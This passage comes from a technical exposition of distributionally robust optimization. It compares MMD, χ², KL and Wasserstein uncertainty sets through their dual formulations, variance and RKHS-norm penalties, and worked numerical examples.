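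Most elements of the RKHS are not the mean embedding of any distribution, so the embeddings available to the adversary are an awkward subset of the ball around $\mu_{\hat P}$. Staib and Jegelka drop this restriction and let the adversary choose any element of the ball. Write that element as $\mu_{\hat P}+v$ with $\|v\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon$. Its inner product with the loss is $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\langle\ell,v\rangle$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the second term is at most $\varepsilon\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$. The adversary reaches that value by pointing $v$ in the direction of $\ell$, that is, with $v=\varepsilon\,\ell/\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}$. Since the relaxed adversary is at least as strong as the real one,

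$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{MMD}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\varepsilon\,\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

The relaxation no longer requires that every point have nonnegative mass or that the masses sum to one. For a characteristic kernel, dropping these two conditions is the only source of slack in the bound. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes the same slack in a different setting, where an RKHS inner product gives the change in a model's risk under a family of reweightings. This formula is exact if the weights may be negative. For true probability distributions, it is exact only over a limited range of reweightings and gives an upper bound beyond that range.

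The two-point example from the first section, with equal weights on 0 and 1 and a bandwidth of 1, shows how loose the relaxation can be. Suppose the domain contains only these two points, and the loss is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The loss has norm $1/\sqrt{1-e^{-1}}\approx1.258$, so the bound is $0.5+1.258\,\varepsilon$.

The real adversary can only shift mass $t$ from 0 to 1. This changes the distribution by an MMD of $0.887\,t$, so the adversary can shift up to $1.127\,\varepsilon$, and the exact worst-case risk is $0.5+1.127\,\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ this risk is 0.613, while the bound is 0.626. The relaxed adversary reaches the higher value by putting weights of 0.424 and 0.626 on the two points, which sum to 1.05 instead of 1.

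Non-negativity starts to matter at larger radii. At $\varepsilon\approx0.44$ the real adversary has moved all the mass to the point 1, and the worst-case risk stays at 1 for every larger radius, while the bound keeps rising without limit.

The slack is easier to see with a constant loss. If a model's loss is 1 everywhere, no change of distribution can raise its expected loss, so the correct penalty is zero. On the two-point domain, however, the constant function 1 has norm 1.116, so the bound adds $1.116\,\varepsilon$. On an interval, the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains no constant function except zero, so the bound is infinite.

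### The norm of the loss is not the norm of the model

Kernel methods have long penalized the RKHS norm of the fitted function. Kernel ridge regression, for example, chooses a function $g$ from the RKHS to minimize squared error plus a multiple of $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. The MMD bound instead penalizes the RKHS norm of the loss. If a target function $h$ supplies the labels, the loss is $(g(x)-h(x))^2$ and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|(g-h)^2\|_{\mathcal H}$. This penalty is zero when the model matches the target exactly, even if the target is very rough, whereas the ridge penalty is still a multiple of $\|h\|_{\mathcal H}^2$.

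The loss may also lie outside the space that contains the model. For example, if the model is a single Gaussian bump with bandwidth $\sigma$ and the target is zero, the loss is the square of the bump, which is a narrower bump with bandwidth $\sigma/\sqrt2$. This narrower bump is not in the RKHS of the original kernel, so its norm there is infinite.

Staib and Jegelka deal with this by measuring the loss with a narrower kernel. They prove that for any two functions $f$ and $g$ in the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$,

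$$\|fg\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\;\le\;\|f\|_\sigma\,\|g\|_\sigma,$$

where the subscripts give the bandwidth that defines each norm. Expanding the square and applying the triangle inequality then bounds the norm of the loss by $\|g^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+\|h^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}+2\|g\|_\sigma\|h\|_\sigma$. The learner can control this without knowing $h$, but a perfect fit no longer comes free.

The expansion suggests using $\|g^2\|_{\sigma/\sqrt2}$ on its own as a regularizer. In 2019 Staib and Jegelka compared it with the usual $\|g\|_\sigma^2$ on a synthetic one-dimensional regression problem, using 1,000 examples with little noise and then 100 examples with much more noise. With a well-chosen penalty weight, the new regularizer gave lower population risk in both cases, and its performance declined more slowly when the weight was too small. This is weak evidence for MMD sets because the experiment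 tested only one term of an upper bound, on data without distribution shift.

### An exact dual

Zhu and colleagues removed the slack altogether. On a compact domain $\mathcal X$, and for an upper semicontinuous loss, they proved that

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{MMD}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{f_0\in\mathbb{R},\,f\in\mathcal H}\;\left\{f_0+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\right\}$$

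$$\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x)\le f_0+f(x)\quad\text{for all }x\in\mathcal X.$$

The right-hand side is the dual of the adversary's problem. It replaces the search for a worst-case distribution with a minimization over a constant $f_0$ and an RKHS function $f$ whose sum is at least as large as the loss everywhere in the domain. The objective is the average of $f_0 + f$ over the training data plus $\varepsilon$ times the RKHS norm of $f$. The learner can minimize over $\theta$, $f_0$ and $f$ together, and this joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$.

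Half of the theorem takes one line. If $f_0+f$ lies above the loss and $Q$ is in the ball, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;f_0+\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;\le\;f_0+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f]+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

Every feasible pair therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The best pair gives a bound equal to that risk, which is harder to prove. Zhu and colleagues do so with a separating hyperplane in the RKHS.

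If the loss is in the RKHS, the pair $f_0=0$, $f=\ell$ is feasible and gives the norm bound, but there is usually a better pair. In the two-point example, choosing the constant $f_0$ well makes the bound exact for every $\varepsilon$. With $f_0=\tfrac12$ and $f$ equal to $-\tfrac12$ at 0 and $\tfrac12$ at 1, the sum still equals the loss at both points, but $f$ has a norm of only 1.127 and averages zero over the data. This pair gives the exact value, $0.5+1.127\,\varepsilon$, up to $\varepsilon\approx0.44$. Beyond that, the pair $f_0=1$, $f=0$ is better and gives the correct limit of 1.

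The loss need not belong to the RKHS, because the dual only requires an RKHS function that lies above it. Suppose the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1 and the loss is a Gaussian bump of height 1 with bandwidth $s$. The loss has RKHS norm 1 at $s=1$ and 1.26 at $s=0.75$. At $s=0.7$ the norm is infinite, although the loss has hardly changed. The dual has no such jump, because $k(0,\cdot)$ lies above the narrower bump and has norm 1. The worst-case risk at $s=0.7$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ plus the average of $k(0,\cdot)$ over the data. For more general losses, the theory relies on universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, whose RKHS functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact domain arbitrarily well.

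Whether the dual is useful still depends on the domain. If the loss is unbounded above on the domain and the kernel is bounded, no feasible pair exists, because every function in the RKHS is bounded. Chen and colleagues similarly note that the norm bound MMD analyses usually rely on does not apply to such losses. In the primal problem, this corresponds to the adversary moving a fixed share of the mass arbitrarily far away.

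At the optimum, $f_0+f$ equals the loss wherever the worst distribution puts mass. Suppose that $Q^*$ attains the worst case and that the pair $(f_0,f)$ is optimal. Both inequalities in the short proof above then become equalities. The first equality means that $f_0+f-\ell$ averages zero under $Q^*$, and since this difference is never negative, it must be zero wherever $Q^*$ puts mass. Zhu and colleagues plot this for a least-squares problem with five data points, where a smooth curve lies over the loss and meets it exactly at the support of the worst distribution. A larger $\varepsilon$ increases the penalty on roughness, which pushes the curve towards a flat line at the maximum loss.

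### Why checking the data points is not enough

The constraint $\ell(x)\le f_0+f(x)$ applies at every point in the domain, usually infinitely many of them. Zhu and colleagues devised the one-point example in the previous section to show that checking the constraint only at the training examples can fail completely.

In that example the loss is zero at the only data point, so $f_0=0$ and $f=0$ satisfy the constraint there, and the program returns a worst-case risk of zero when the true value is at least ½. The pair violates the constraint at the unseen point $x=2$, where the loss is 1.

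Checking the constraints only at the training examples solves the dual of a smaller problem, in which the adversary can reweight the training data but cannot move mass elsewhere. With one data point, the adversary can do nothing. Checking more points gives it more places to put mass, but the computed worst case can still be too low. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) applies the same dual and finds that, for general kernels, the infinite set of constraints has no tractable finite form. It therefore tightens the constraints at the sampled points enough that the result is again an upper bound on the worst case.

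### The f-divergence dual needs two numbers instead of a function

For an f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ on the training data, the adversary chooses a density ratio $r(x)\ge0$ with mean 1 and $\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f(r)]\le\rho$. (Here $f$ is again the convex function that defines the divergence, as in the first section.) Attach a multiplier $\lambda_0$ to the condition on the mean and a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the condition on the divergence. The remaining maximization then splits into a separate problem for each training example, because the divergence treats every point on its own:

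$$\sup_{r\ge0}\;\{r\,(\ell-\lambda_0)-\lambda f(r)\}=\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\right),\qquad f^*(t)=\sup_{r\ge0}\{rt-f(r)\}.$$

The function $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda_0,\,\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda_0+\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

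Kuhn and colleagues prove this equality for every positive radius, provided that $f$ is continuous at 1 and the set contains only distributions on the nominal support. The learner optimizes only two extra numbers, however many examples there are, whereas the MMD dual involves optimizing over a function. If a total variation set also includes distributions that put probability on unseen points, the dual gains the constraint $\lambda_0+\lambda/2\ge\ell(x)$ for every $x$ in the domain. No finite $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda$ can satisfy this constraint when the loss has no upper limit.

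For χ², the conjugate is $f^*(t)=(1+t/2)_+^2-1$, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Substituting $\eta=\lambda_0-2\lambda$ and minimizing over $\lambda$ leaves

$$\sup_{Q:\,\chi^2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\eta}\;\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]}\right\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a threshold on the loss. The worst distribution gives no weight to examples with losses below it, and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. If the radius is small enough that every loss is above the threshold, the minimum has a simple form:

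$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)}.$$

The expression equals the worst-case loss as long as no training loss is more than $1/\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations below the mean. At larger radii it is still an upper bound, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Two other cases recur in this literature. For KL, minimizing over $\lambda_0$ gives $\inf_{\lambda>0}\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\}$, which is where the exponential-moment condition in the previous section comes from. The other case replaces the limit on the average of $f(r)$ with a cap on every ratio, $r\le1/\alpha$. The dual then becomes

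$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)=\inf_\eta\;\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[(\ell-\eta)_+]\right\},$$

the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary may count any example up to ten times over, and does best by spreading all the weight over the worst tenth.

Minimizing the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, instead of using the dual, can favor a worse model when the radius is large. Suppose there are two training examples and $\rho=4$, which makes the multiple 2. A model with losses of 0 and 1 scores $0.5+2\times0.5=1.5$, and a model with losses of 0.9 and 1 scores $0.95+2\times0.05=1.05$. The second model is worse on one example and no better on the other, but it gets the lower score because its losses are more even. The true worst-case risk is 1 for both. DRO avoids this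 defect because its weights on the examples are non-negative, so lowering a loss can never raise the worst-case risk. DRO also keeps the problem convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$, whereas Kuhn and colleagues point out that minimizing a combination of mean and variance can be NP-hard even then.

### The three penalties compared

For small radii, the penalty depends on the kind of uncertainty set. In *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zeng and Lam (2021) list the standard deviation of the loss for f-divergences, a gradient or Lipschitz norm for Wasserstein distances, and the RKHS norm for MMD.

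The standard deviation is not peculiar to χ². Any smooth $f$ looks like a parabola near 1, and if its second derivative there is 2, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case risk of a bounded loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)}+o(\sqrt\rho).$$

For KL, $f''(1) = 1$, so the penalty is $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the training losses. The result doesn't apply to total variation, because that $f$ has a kink at 1. With a small total variation radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary moves probability mass $\varepsilon$ from the training example with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, so the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the range of the training losses.

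For a 1-Wasserstein ball, the penalty is the bound from the previous section, $\varepsilon$ times the steepest slope (the Lipschitz constant) of the loss. Kuhn and colleagues show that this bound is exact if the loss is convex and the domain is the whole space. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the squared distances moved and takes the square root, gives a milder leading term. For a sufficiently smooth loss, this term is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\|\nabla\ell\|^2]}$ (with the Euclidean norm), so to first order the penalty depends only on the slopes at the training examples.

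In the two-point example, if each radius is just large enough for the ball to include the reweighting to (0.25, 0.75), the true worst-case risk is 0.75 in every case, 0.25 above the average loss.

| Uncertainty set | Penalty | Radius | Value of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\sqrt{2\rho}$ × standard deviation | 0.131 | 0.256 |
| χ² | $\sqrt{\rho}$ × standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 1-Wasserstein | $\varepsilon$ × Lipschitz constant | 0.25 | 0.250 |
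| MMD | $\varepsilon$ × RKHS norm of $\ell$ | 0.222 | 0.279 |
| MMD, best constant removed | $\varepsilon$ × RKHS norm of $\ell-\tfrac12$ | 0.222 | 0.250 |

The penalties agree here because the domain is tiny. On richer data they measure different properties of a model. The standard deviation depends only on the training losses, so a network that fits every training example perfectly has zero penalty under a KL or χ² ball of any size. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere in the domain, including far from the data, and does not depend on the level of the loss. The RKHS norm also depends on the loss between and beyond the training examples. For a Gaussian kernel it is at least $\sigma$ times the Lipschitz constant, and it can be infinite even for a loss with gentle slopes, as with the bump of bandwidth 0.7.

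Staib and Jegelka argued that MMD has an advantage here because the RKHS norm gives a true upper bound, whereas the Wasserstein penalties, apart from special cases, were only approximations for small radii. Later work has narrowed that advantage. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues includes a 2023 theorem that bounds the worst case for every whole-number order of Wasserstein distance by adding terms in the higher derivatives of the loss. For order 2, the extra term is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Neither kind of penalty is easy to evaluate in general, because computing a Lipschitz constant can be NP-hard even for convex losses, and the RKHS norm of a neural network's loss has no usable formula.

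The exact duals differ in the same way. Zhu and colleagues extend theirs to any integral probability metric, and for 1-Wasserstein the function above the loss may have any slope up to some $\lambda$, at a cost of $\lambda\varepsilon$. The lowest such function has a formula, which gives

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\sup_{x}\,\left[\ell(x)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)\right]\right\}.$$

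In effect, the adversary moves each training example to the point where the loss minus the transport cost is highest. No comparable formula gives the best $f$ in an RKHS, so an algorithm has to search for it.

### One identity for all integral probability metrics

Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, proved that every integral probability metric turns DRO into regularization. Let $\mathcal F$ be the metric's class of test functions. The result uses two measures of a function $h$:

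- $J(h)=\sup_x h(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]$, the most that an adversary without any distance limit could gain.
- $\Theta(h)$, the smallest factor by which one has to stretch the convex hull of $\mathcal F$ (strictly, its closure) before it contains $h$. This is the RKHS norm for MMD and the Lipschitz constant for 1-Wasserstein.

On a compact domain, and for any bounded measurable loss,

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\inf_{h_1+h_2=\ell}\left\{J(h_1)+\varepsilon\,\Theta(h_2)\right\}.$$

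The formula splits the loss into two parts and bounds the adversary's gain on each separately. One part may be rough if it never rises far above its average, but the other has to be simple by the standard of the test functions. For MMD, this is another form of the dual of Zhu and colleagues. Setting $h_2=f$ recovers it, because the lowest constant $f_0$ that keeps $f_0+f$ above the loss is $\sup_x(\ell-f)$.

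Any split gives an upper bound. Putting the whole loss into $h_2$ gives $\varepsilon\,\Theta(\ell)$, which for MMD is Staib and Jegelka's penalty. Putting a constant $b$ into $h_1$ adds nothing to the penalty, since a constant equals its average, so the penalty is at most $\varepsilon\inf_b\Theta(\ell-b)$. This corrects the bound for constant losses, and in the two-point example it gives the exact factor of 1.127.

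A less trivial split can lower the Wasserstein penalty too. Husain's example is the loss $\sin 2t+t$ with a normal distribution centred at 0 and $\varepsilon=1$. The Lipschitz constant is 3, so the usual penalty is 3. With $\sin 2t$ as the first part and $t$ as the second, each part contributes 1, so the penalty is at most 2. The split helps because the sine wave, though steep, never rises more than 1 above its average.

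Husain also characterizes when the plain penalty $\varepsilon\,\Theta(\ell)$ is exact. For MMD and a nonzero loss, this holds if and only if the loss is a positive multiple of $\mu_Q-\mu_{\hat P}$ for some distribution $Q$ at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $\hat P$. The relaxed adversary's optimal element of the ball must therefore be the embedding of an actual distribution. In the two-point example, every such difference takes opposite values at 0 and 1. The shifted loss $\ell-\tfrac12$ has this form, but $\ell$ does not.

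The identity also yields the standard-deviation penalty. Suppose the test functions are those with a mean square of at most 1 under some distribution $\nu$. Then $\Theta(\ell)$ is the root mean square of the loss under $\nu$, and subtracting the best constant from the loss reduces this to the standard deviation. If $\nu$ is the nominal distribution, the metric equals the square root of the χ²-divergence for any reweighting of the data. This is consistent with the theorem that total variation is essentially the only f-divergence among the integral probability metrics, because the class of test functions here changes with the nominal distribution.

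The test functions determine the penalty, so one can also choose them to fit the problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) builds its uncertainty set from the problem's losses. If the class of test functions contains the loss of every candidate model, then $\Theta(\ell)\le1$ for each of them, and no model's worst-case risk can exceed its average loss by more than $\varepsilon$. A Gaussian RKHS gives no such uniform limit, and at the same radius the penalty can be far larger for a model whose loss is rough at the kernel's scale than for one whose loss is smooth.

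## What can the adversary do if it may only reweight the training examples?

The exact MMD dual and the norm bound are both hard to compute for a neural network. Staib and Jegelka avoid this difficulty by weakening the adversary, which may change the weights of the $n$ training examples but may not put mass anywhere else. A χ² adversary around the same data has the same restriction, so one can compare the two sets on each reweighting.

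### The constraint on the weights

Let the adversary choose $Q=\sum_i w_i\delta_{x_i}$, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and let $v_i=w_i-\tfrac1n$ be the change in the weight of example $i$. The difference between the two mean embeddings is then $\sum_i v_i k(x_i,\cdot)$. Its squared norm is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,\hat P)=\sum_{i,j}v_iv_jk(x_i,x_j)=\left(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\right)^{\!\top}K\left(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\right)\le\varepsilon^2,$$

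where $K$ is the kernel matrix, with entries $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$, and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. For a Gaussian kernel the diagonal entries are all 1. Since $\chi^2(Q,\hat P)=n\sum_i v_i^2$, separating the diagonal from the rest gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,\hat P)=\frac{\chi^2(Q,\hat P)}{n}+\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)\,v_iv_j.$$

The two sets differ only in the second sum. If two similar examples both gain weight, the product of their weight changes is positive and the MMD goes up. If one gains what the other loses, the product is negative and the two changes partly cancel. MMD therefore penalizes moving weight from one region of the data to another more heavily than χ² does, and penalizes moving it among neighbours less.

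The same comparison appears in terms of density ratios in work on generating samples. Chen, Mustafi and colleagues (2024), in *(De)-regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow*, show that χ² is the squared size of the centred ratio $r-1$, and that squared MMD is the same quantity after the kernel has smoothed the ratio. On a finite sample, one can split any reweighting into $n$ patterns, the eigenvectors of $K$. If $a_j$ is the amplitude of pattern $j$ and $\varrho_j$ is the matching eigenvalue of $K/n$, then

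$$\chi^2=\sum_j a_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_j\varrho_j a_j^2.$$

For a Gaussian kernel the eigenvalues sum to 1. The large eigenvalues usually belong to patterns that vary slowly across the data. Patterns that alternate between neighbours have eigenvalues close to zero, so an MMD adversary can use them at high amplitude. The paper also defines a distance that replaces $\varrho_j$ with $(1+\lambda)\varrho_j/(\varrho_j+\lambda)$. This distance tends to χ² as $\lambda$ goes to zero and to squared MMD as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, so one could use it to build reweighting sets between the two.

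### The closed-form penalty

Let $\ell$ now be the vector of training losses. The adversary maximizes $\ell^\top v$ subject to $v^\top Kv\le\varepsilon^2$, $\mathbf 1^\top v=0$ and $v_i\ge-\tfrac1n$. Suppose that the radius is small enough for the last condition not to bind, and that $K$ is invertible, as it is for a Gaussian kernel and distinct points. Because the changes sum to zero, subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from every loss makes no difference to the objective, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

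$$\ell^\top v=\left(K^{-1/2}(\ell-\lambda\mathbf 1)\right)^{\!\top}\left(K^{1/2}v\right)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{(\ell-\lambda\mathbf 1)^\top K^{-1}(\ell-\lambda\mathbf 1)}.$$

This bound holds for every $\lambda$ and is lowest at $\lambda^*=\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\ell\,/\,\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1$. At that value the adversary can reach it, with $v$ proportional to $K^{-1}(\ell-\lambda^*\mathbf 1)$, which sums to zero as required. The worst-case risk is therefore

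$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]+\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell^\top K^{-1}\ell-\frac{(\ell^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1)^2}{\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1}}.$$

This is Lemma 5.1 of Staib and Jegelka, who derive it with Lagrange multipliers.

The term $\ell^\top K^{-1}\ell$ is the squared norm of the smoothest RKHS function that matches the losses at the training points. The penalty is thus $\varepsilon$ times the smallest norm of any RKHS function that matches the training losses up to a constant. The corresponding bound for the unrestricted adversary uses the norm of the loss itself, again up to a constant. This bound is at least as large, because the norm of the loss also depends on how smooth the loss is between the data points.

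In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the radius increases from zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, it is a measure of spread: it is zero only for a constant loss, scales with the loss, and does not change when a constant is added to the loss. Both the standard deviation and the MMD penalty above have these three properties, but the MMD penalty also depends on where in the data the high losses are.

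Four training points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line illustrate this. The kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the χ² ball has radius $n\varepsilon^2=0.04$. In every row, two of the points have loss 1 and two have loss 0, so the average loss is 0.5.

| Losses at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Set | Worst-case weights | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | χ² | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.100 |
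| 0, 0, 1, 1 | MMD | 0.27, 0.11, 0.39, 0.23 | 0.115 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | χ² | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | MMD | 0.15, 0.42, 0.08, 0.35 | 0.264 |

Rearranging the losses does not change the χ² penalty but more than doubles the MMD penalty. In the second row, the MMD adversary takes a little weight off the point at 3, even though the loss there is 1. A χ² adversary would never do this, because its weights always rise with the loss. The MMD adversary gains most by moving weight from 1 to 2, across the jump in the loss, and the small opposite changes at the two ends cancel part of the MMD that this move causes.

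### When MMD becomes χ²

The restricted MMD set turns into a χ² ball, as noted earlier, when the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel goes to zero. In that limit $K$ is the identity matrix, the cross terms vanish, and the χ² ball has radius $\rho=n\varepsilon^2$. The penalty becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\ell^\top\ell-\frac{(\ell^\top\mathbf 1)^2}{n}}=\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\ell)},$$

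the standard-deviation penalty of the previous section.

Staib and Jegelka show that, even when the bandwidth isn't tiny, the MMD set is a χ² ball with a rescaled radius whenever all pairs of different examples are equally similar. If that common similarity is $c$, then $v^\top Kv=(1-c)\,v^\top v$ for any change $v$ in the weights that sums to zero, so the ball has radius $n\varepsilon^2/(1-c)$. When data have many independent features, the distances between pairs of examples tend to be nearly equal. The median heuristic then makes nearly every similarity about 0.61, so the MMD adversary is close to a χ² adversary with radius about $2.5\,n\varepsilon^2$. Most of the difference between MMD and χ² is lost in that case, unless the data have clusters or the kernel uses better features.

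All of this assumes that no weight reaches zero. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) bounds the error from this assumption in the χ² case. If the losses lie in an interval of length $M$, the true rise in expected loss is between $\sqrt\rho\,s-\rho M$ and $\sqrt\rho\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the training losses. (The paper defines χ² with an extra factor of one half, and the bounds here are converted to remove it.) The formula $\sqrt\rho\,s$ is accurate when $\rho$ is small compared with $(s/M)^2$, which with $\rho=n\varepsilon^2$ requires an $\varepsilon$ well below $1/\sqrt n$.

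That radius is smaller than one would choose to cover the population distribution. For a kernel with values up to 1, Zeng and Lam use $\varepsilon=(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n$, and the ball of this radius contains the population distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, $n\varepsilon^2$ is about 11.9, so with $K=I$ the closed form is exact only if no training loss is more than 0.29 standard deviations below the mean, and few loss distributions are that skewed.

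Staib and Jegelka conclude that, for a suitable kernel, MMD DRO is a stronger regularizer than variance, because the unrestricted adversary is at least as strong as the restricted one. This conclusion also holds for small radii but not for large ones. The variance penalty grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ increases, while the worst-case risk can never exceed the highest loss in the domain, so the inequality eventually fails for any bounded loss that varies over the sample.

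### What the restriction gives up

If the adversary may only reweight the training examples, the uncertainty set cannot contain a continuous population distribution, and neither can a χ² ball around the data. With 1,000 examples, an unrestricted MMD ball of radius 0.11 contains the population distribution with 95% confidence. Staib and Jegelka accept that, after the restriction, the worst-case risk is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the true risk.

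A guarantee is possible even when the ball does not contain the population distribution. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded losses and model classes of limited complexity, the true risk of the model chosen with a χ² ball exceeds its worst-case risk by at most a term of order $1/n$, with high probability. This holds because the standard-deviation penalty is about as large as the sampling error in the average loss. Their χ² radius shrinks as $1/n$. For $K=I$, the corresponding MMD radius also shrinks as $1/n$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ needed for coverage. The result does not automatically extend to other kernel matrices.

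When the adversary may only reweight the training examples, the worst-case risk is always finite, as it is with a χ² ball, so the learner no longer has to choose a domain.

Sometimes reweighting can produce every possible distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) study how to choose a design using a small number of expensive trials when its performance also depends on a context the designer can't control, such as the mix of users. They assume a finite list of possible contexts, so every distribution over contexts is a reweighting of the list and the MMD ball can contain the true one. They also require non-negative weights and solve the adversary's problem numerically as a convex program, which avoids the small-radius assumption.

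### Near-duplicates with different losses

The two examples that follow are not from the literature; the figures come directly from the definitions above.

Take two training points with losses 1 and 0 and similarity $c$. The adversary can only move a mass $t$ from the second point to the first, so $v=(t,-t)$ and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=t^2+t^2-2ct^2=2(1-c)\,t^2.$$

At radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary moves weight $t=\varepsilon/\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ from the second point to the bad point, where $c$ is the similarity between them. This raises the expected loss by $t$, until the second point has no weight left at $t=\tfrac12$. The increase is $0.71\varepsilon$ if the points are completely dissimilar, and $1.13\varepsilon$ at a similarity of 0.61, as in the two-point example of the earlier sections. At a similarity of 0.99 it is $7.1\varepsilon$, and the adversary can move all the weight to the bad point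 with a radius of 0.071. The χ² divergence of the same transfer is $4t^2$ regardless of the similarity.

For two points with losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the gain is $\varepsilon\,|\ell_1-\ell_2|/\sqrt{2-2c}$. The denominator is the distance between the two points in the RKHS, so the gain is $\varepsilon$ times the slope of the loss with respect to that distance. If the loss is smooth at the kernel's scale, near-duplicates have nearly equal losses, and the adversary gains little by moving weight between them. The adversary can gain much more when the loss depends on something the kernel does not compare, such as the labels of two almost identical photographs when the kernel compares only images. If the kernel also compares labels and is zero when they differ, the photographs have a similarity of zero and the gain returns to $0.71\varepsilon$.

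Near-duplicates also make the closed-form penalty unreliable in large samples. Suppose 1,000 examples include one such pair, with similarity 0.99 and losses 1 and 0. The second point has a weight of only 0.001, so moving all of it to the first raises the expected loss by 0.001 and takes an MMD of 0.00014. The closed form does not include the limit on weights, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ this pair alone makes the penalty at least 0.71. A learner who minimized the penalty would focus mostly on two examples that hardly matter.

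The same quantity appears in the analysis by Kirschner and colleagues. Their bound on the harm from distribution shift grows with $\sqrt{f^\top K^{-1}f}$, where $f$ lists the rewards of a design across the contexts. A crude upper bound on this term uses the largest eigenvalue of $K^{-1}$, which is 100 for two contexts with similarity 0.99. They point out that the actual value can be much smaller, as it is when similar contexts give similar rewards.

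### A group of 95 and a group of 5

Now let the training data contain 95 identical points from group A and 5 identical points from group B, with similarity $c$ between the groups. The adversary moves a mass $\delta$ from A to B and spreads it evenly within each group. In the RKHS this shifts the mean embedding by $\delta$ times the difference between the two groups' bumps, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\delta\sqrt{2-2c},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{\delta^2}{0.95}+\frac{\delta^2}{0.05}\approx21.05\,\delta^2.$$

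The group sizes appear in the χ² formula but not in the MMD formula.

| New share of B | χ² | KL | MMD, $c=0$ | MMD, $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (doubled) | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.067 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 19 | 3.0 | 1.34 | 0.42 |

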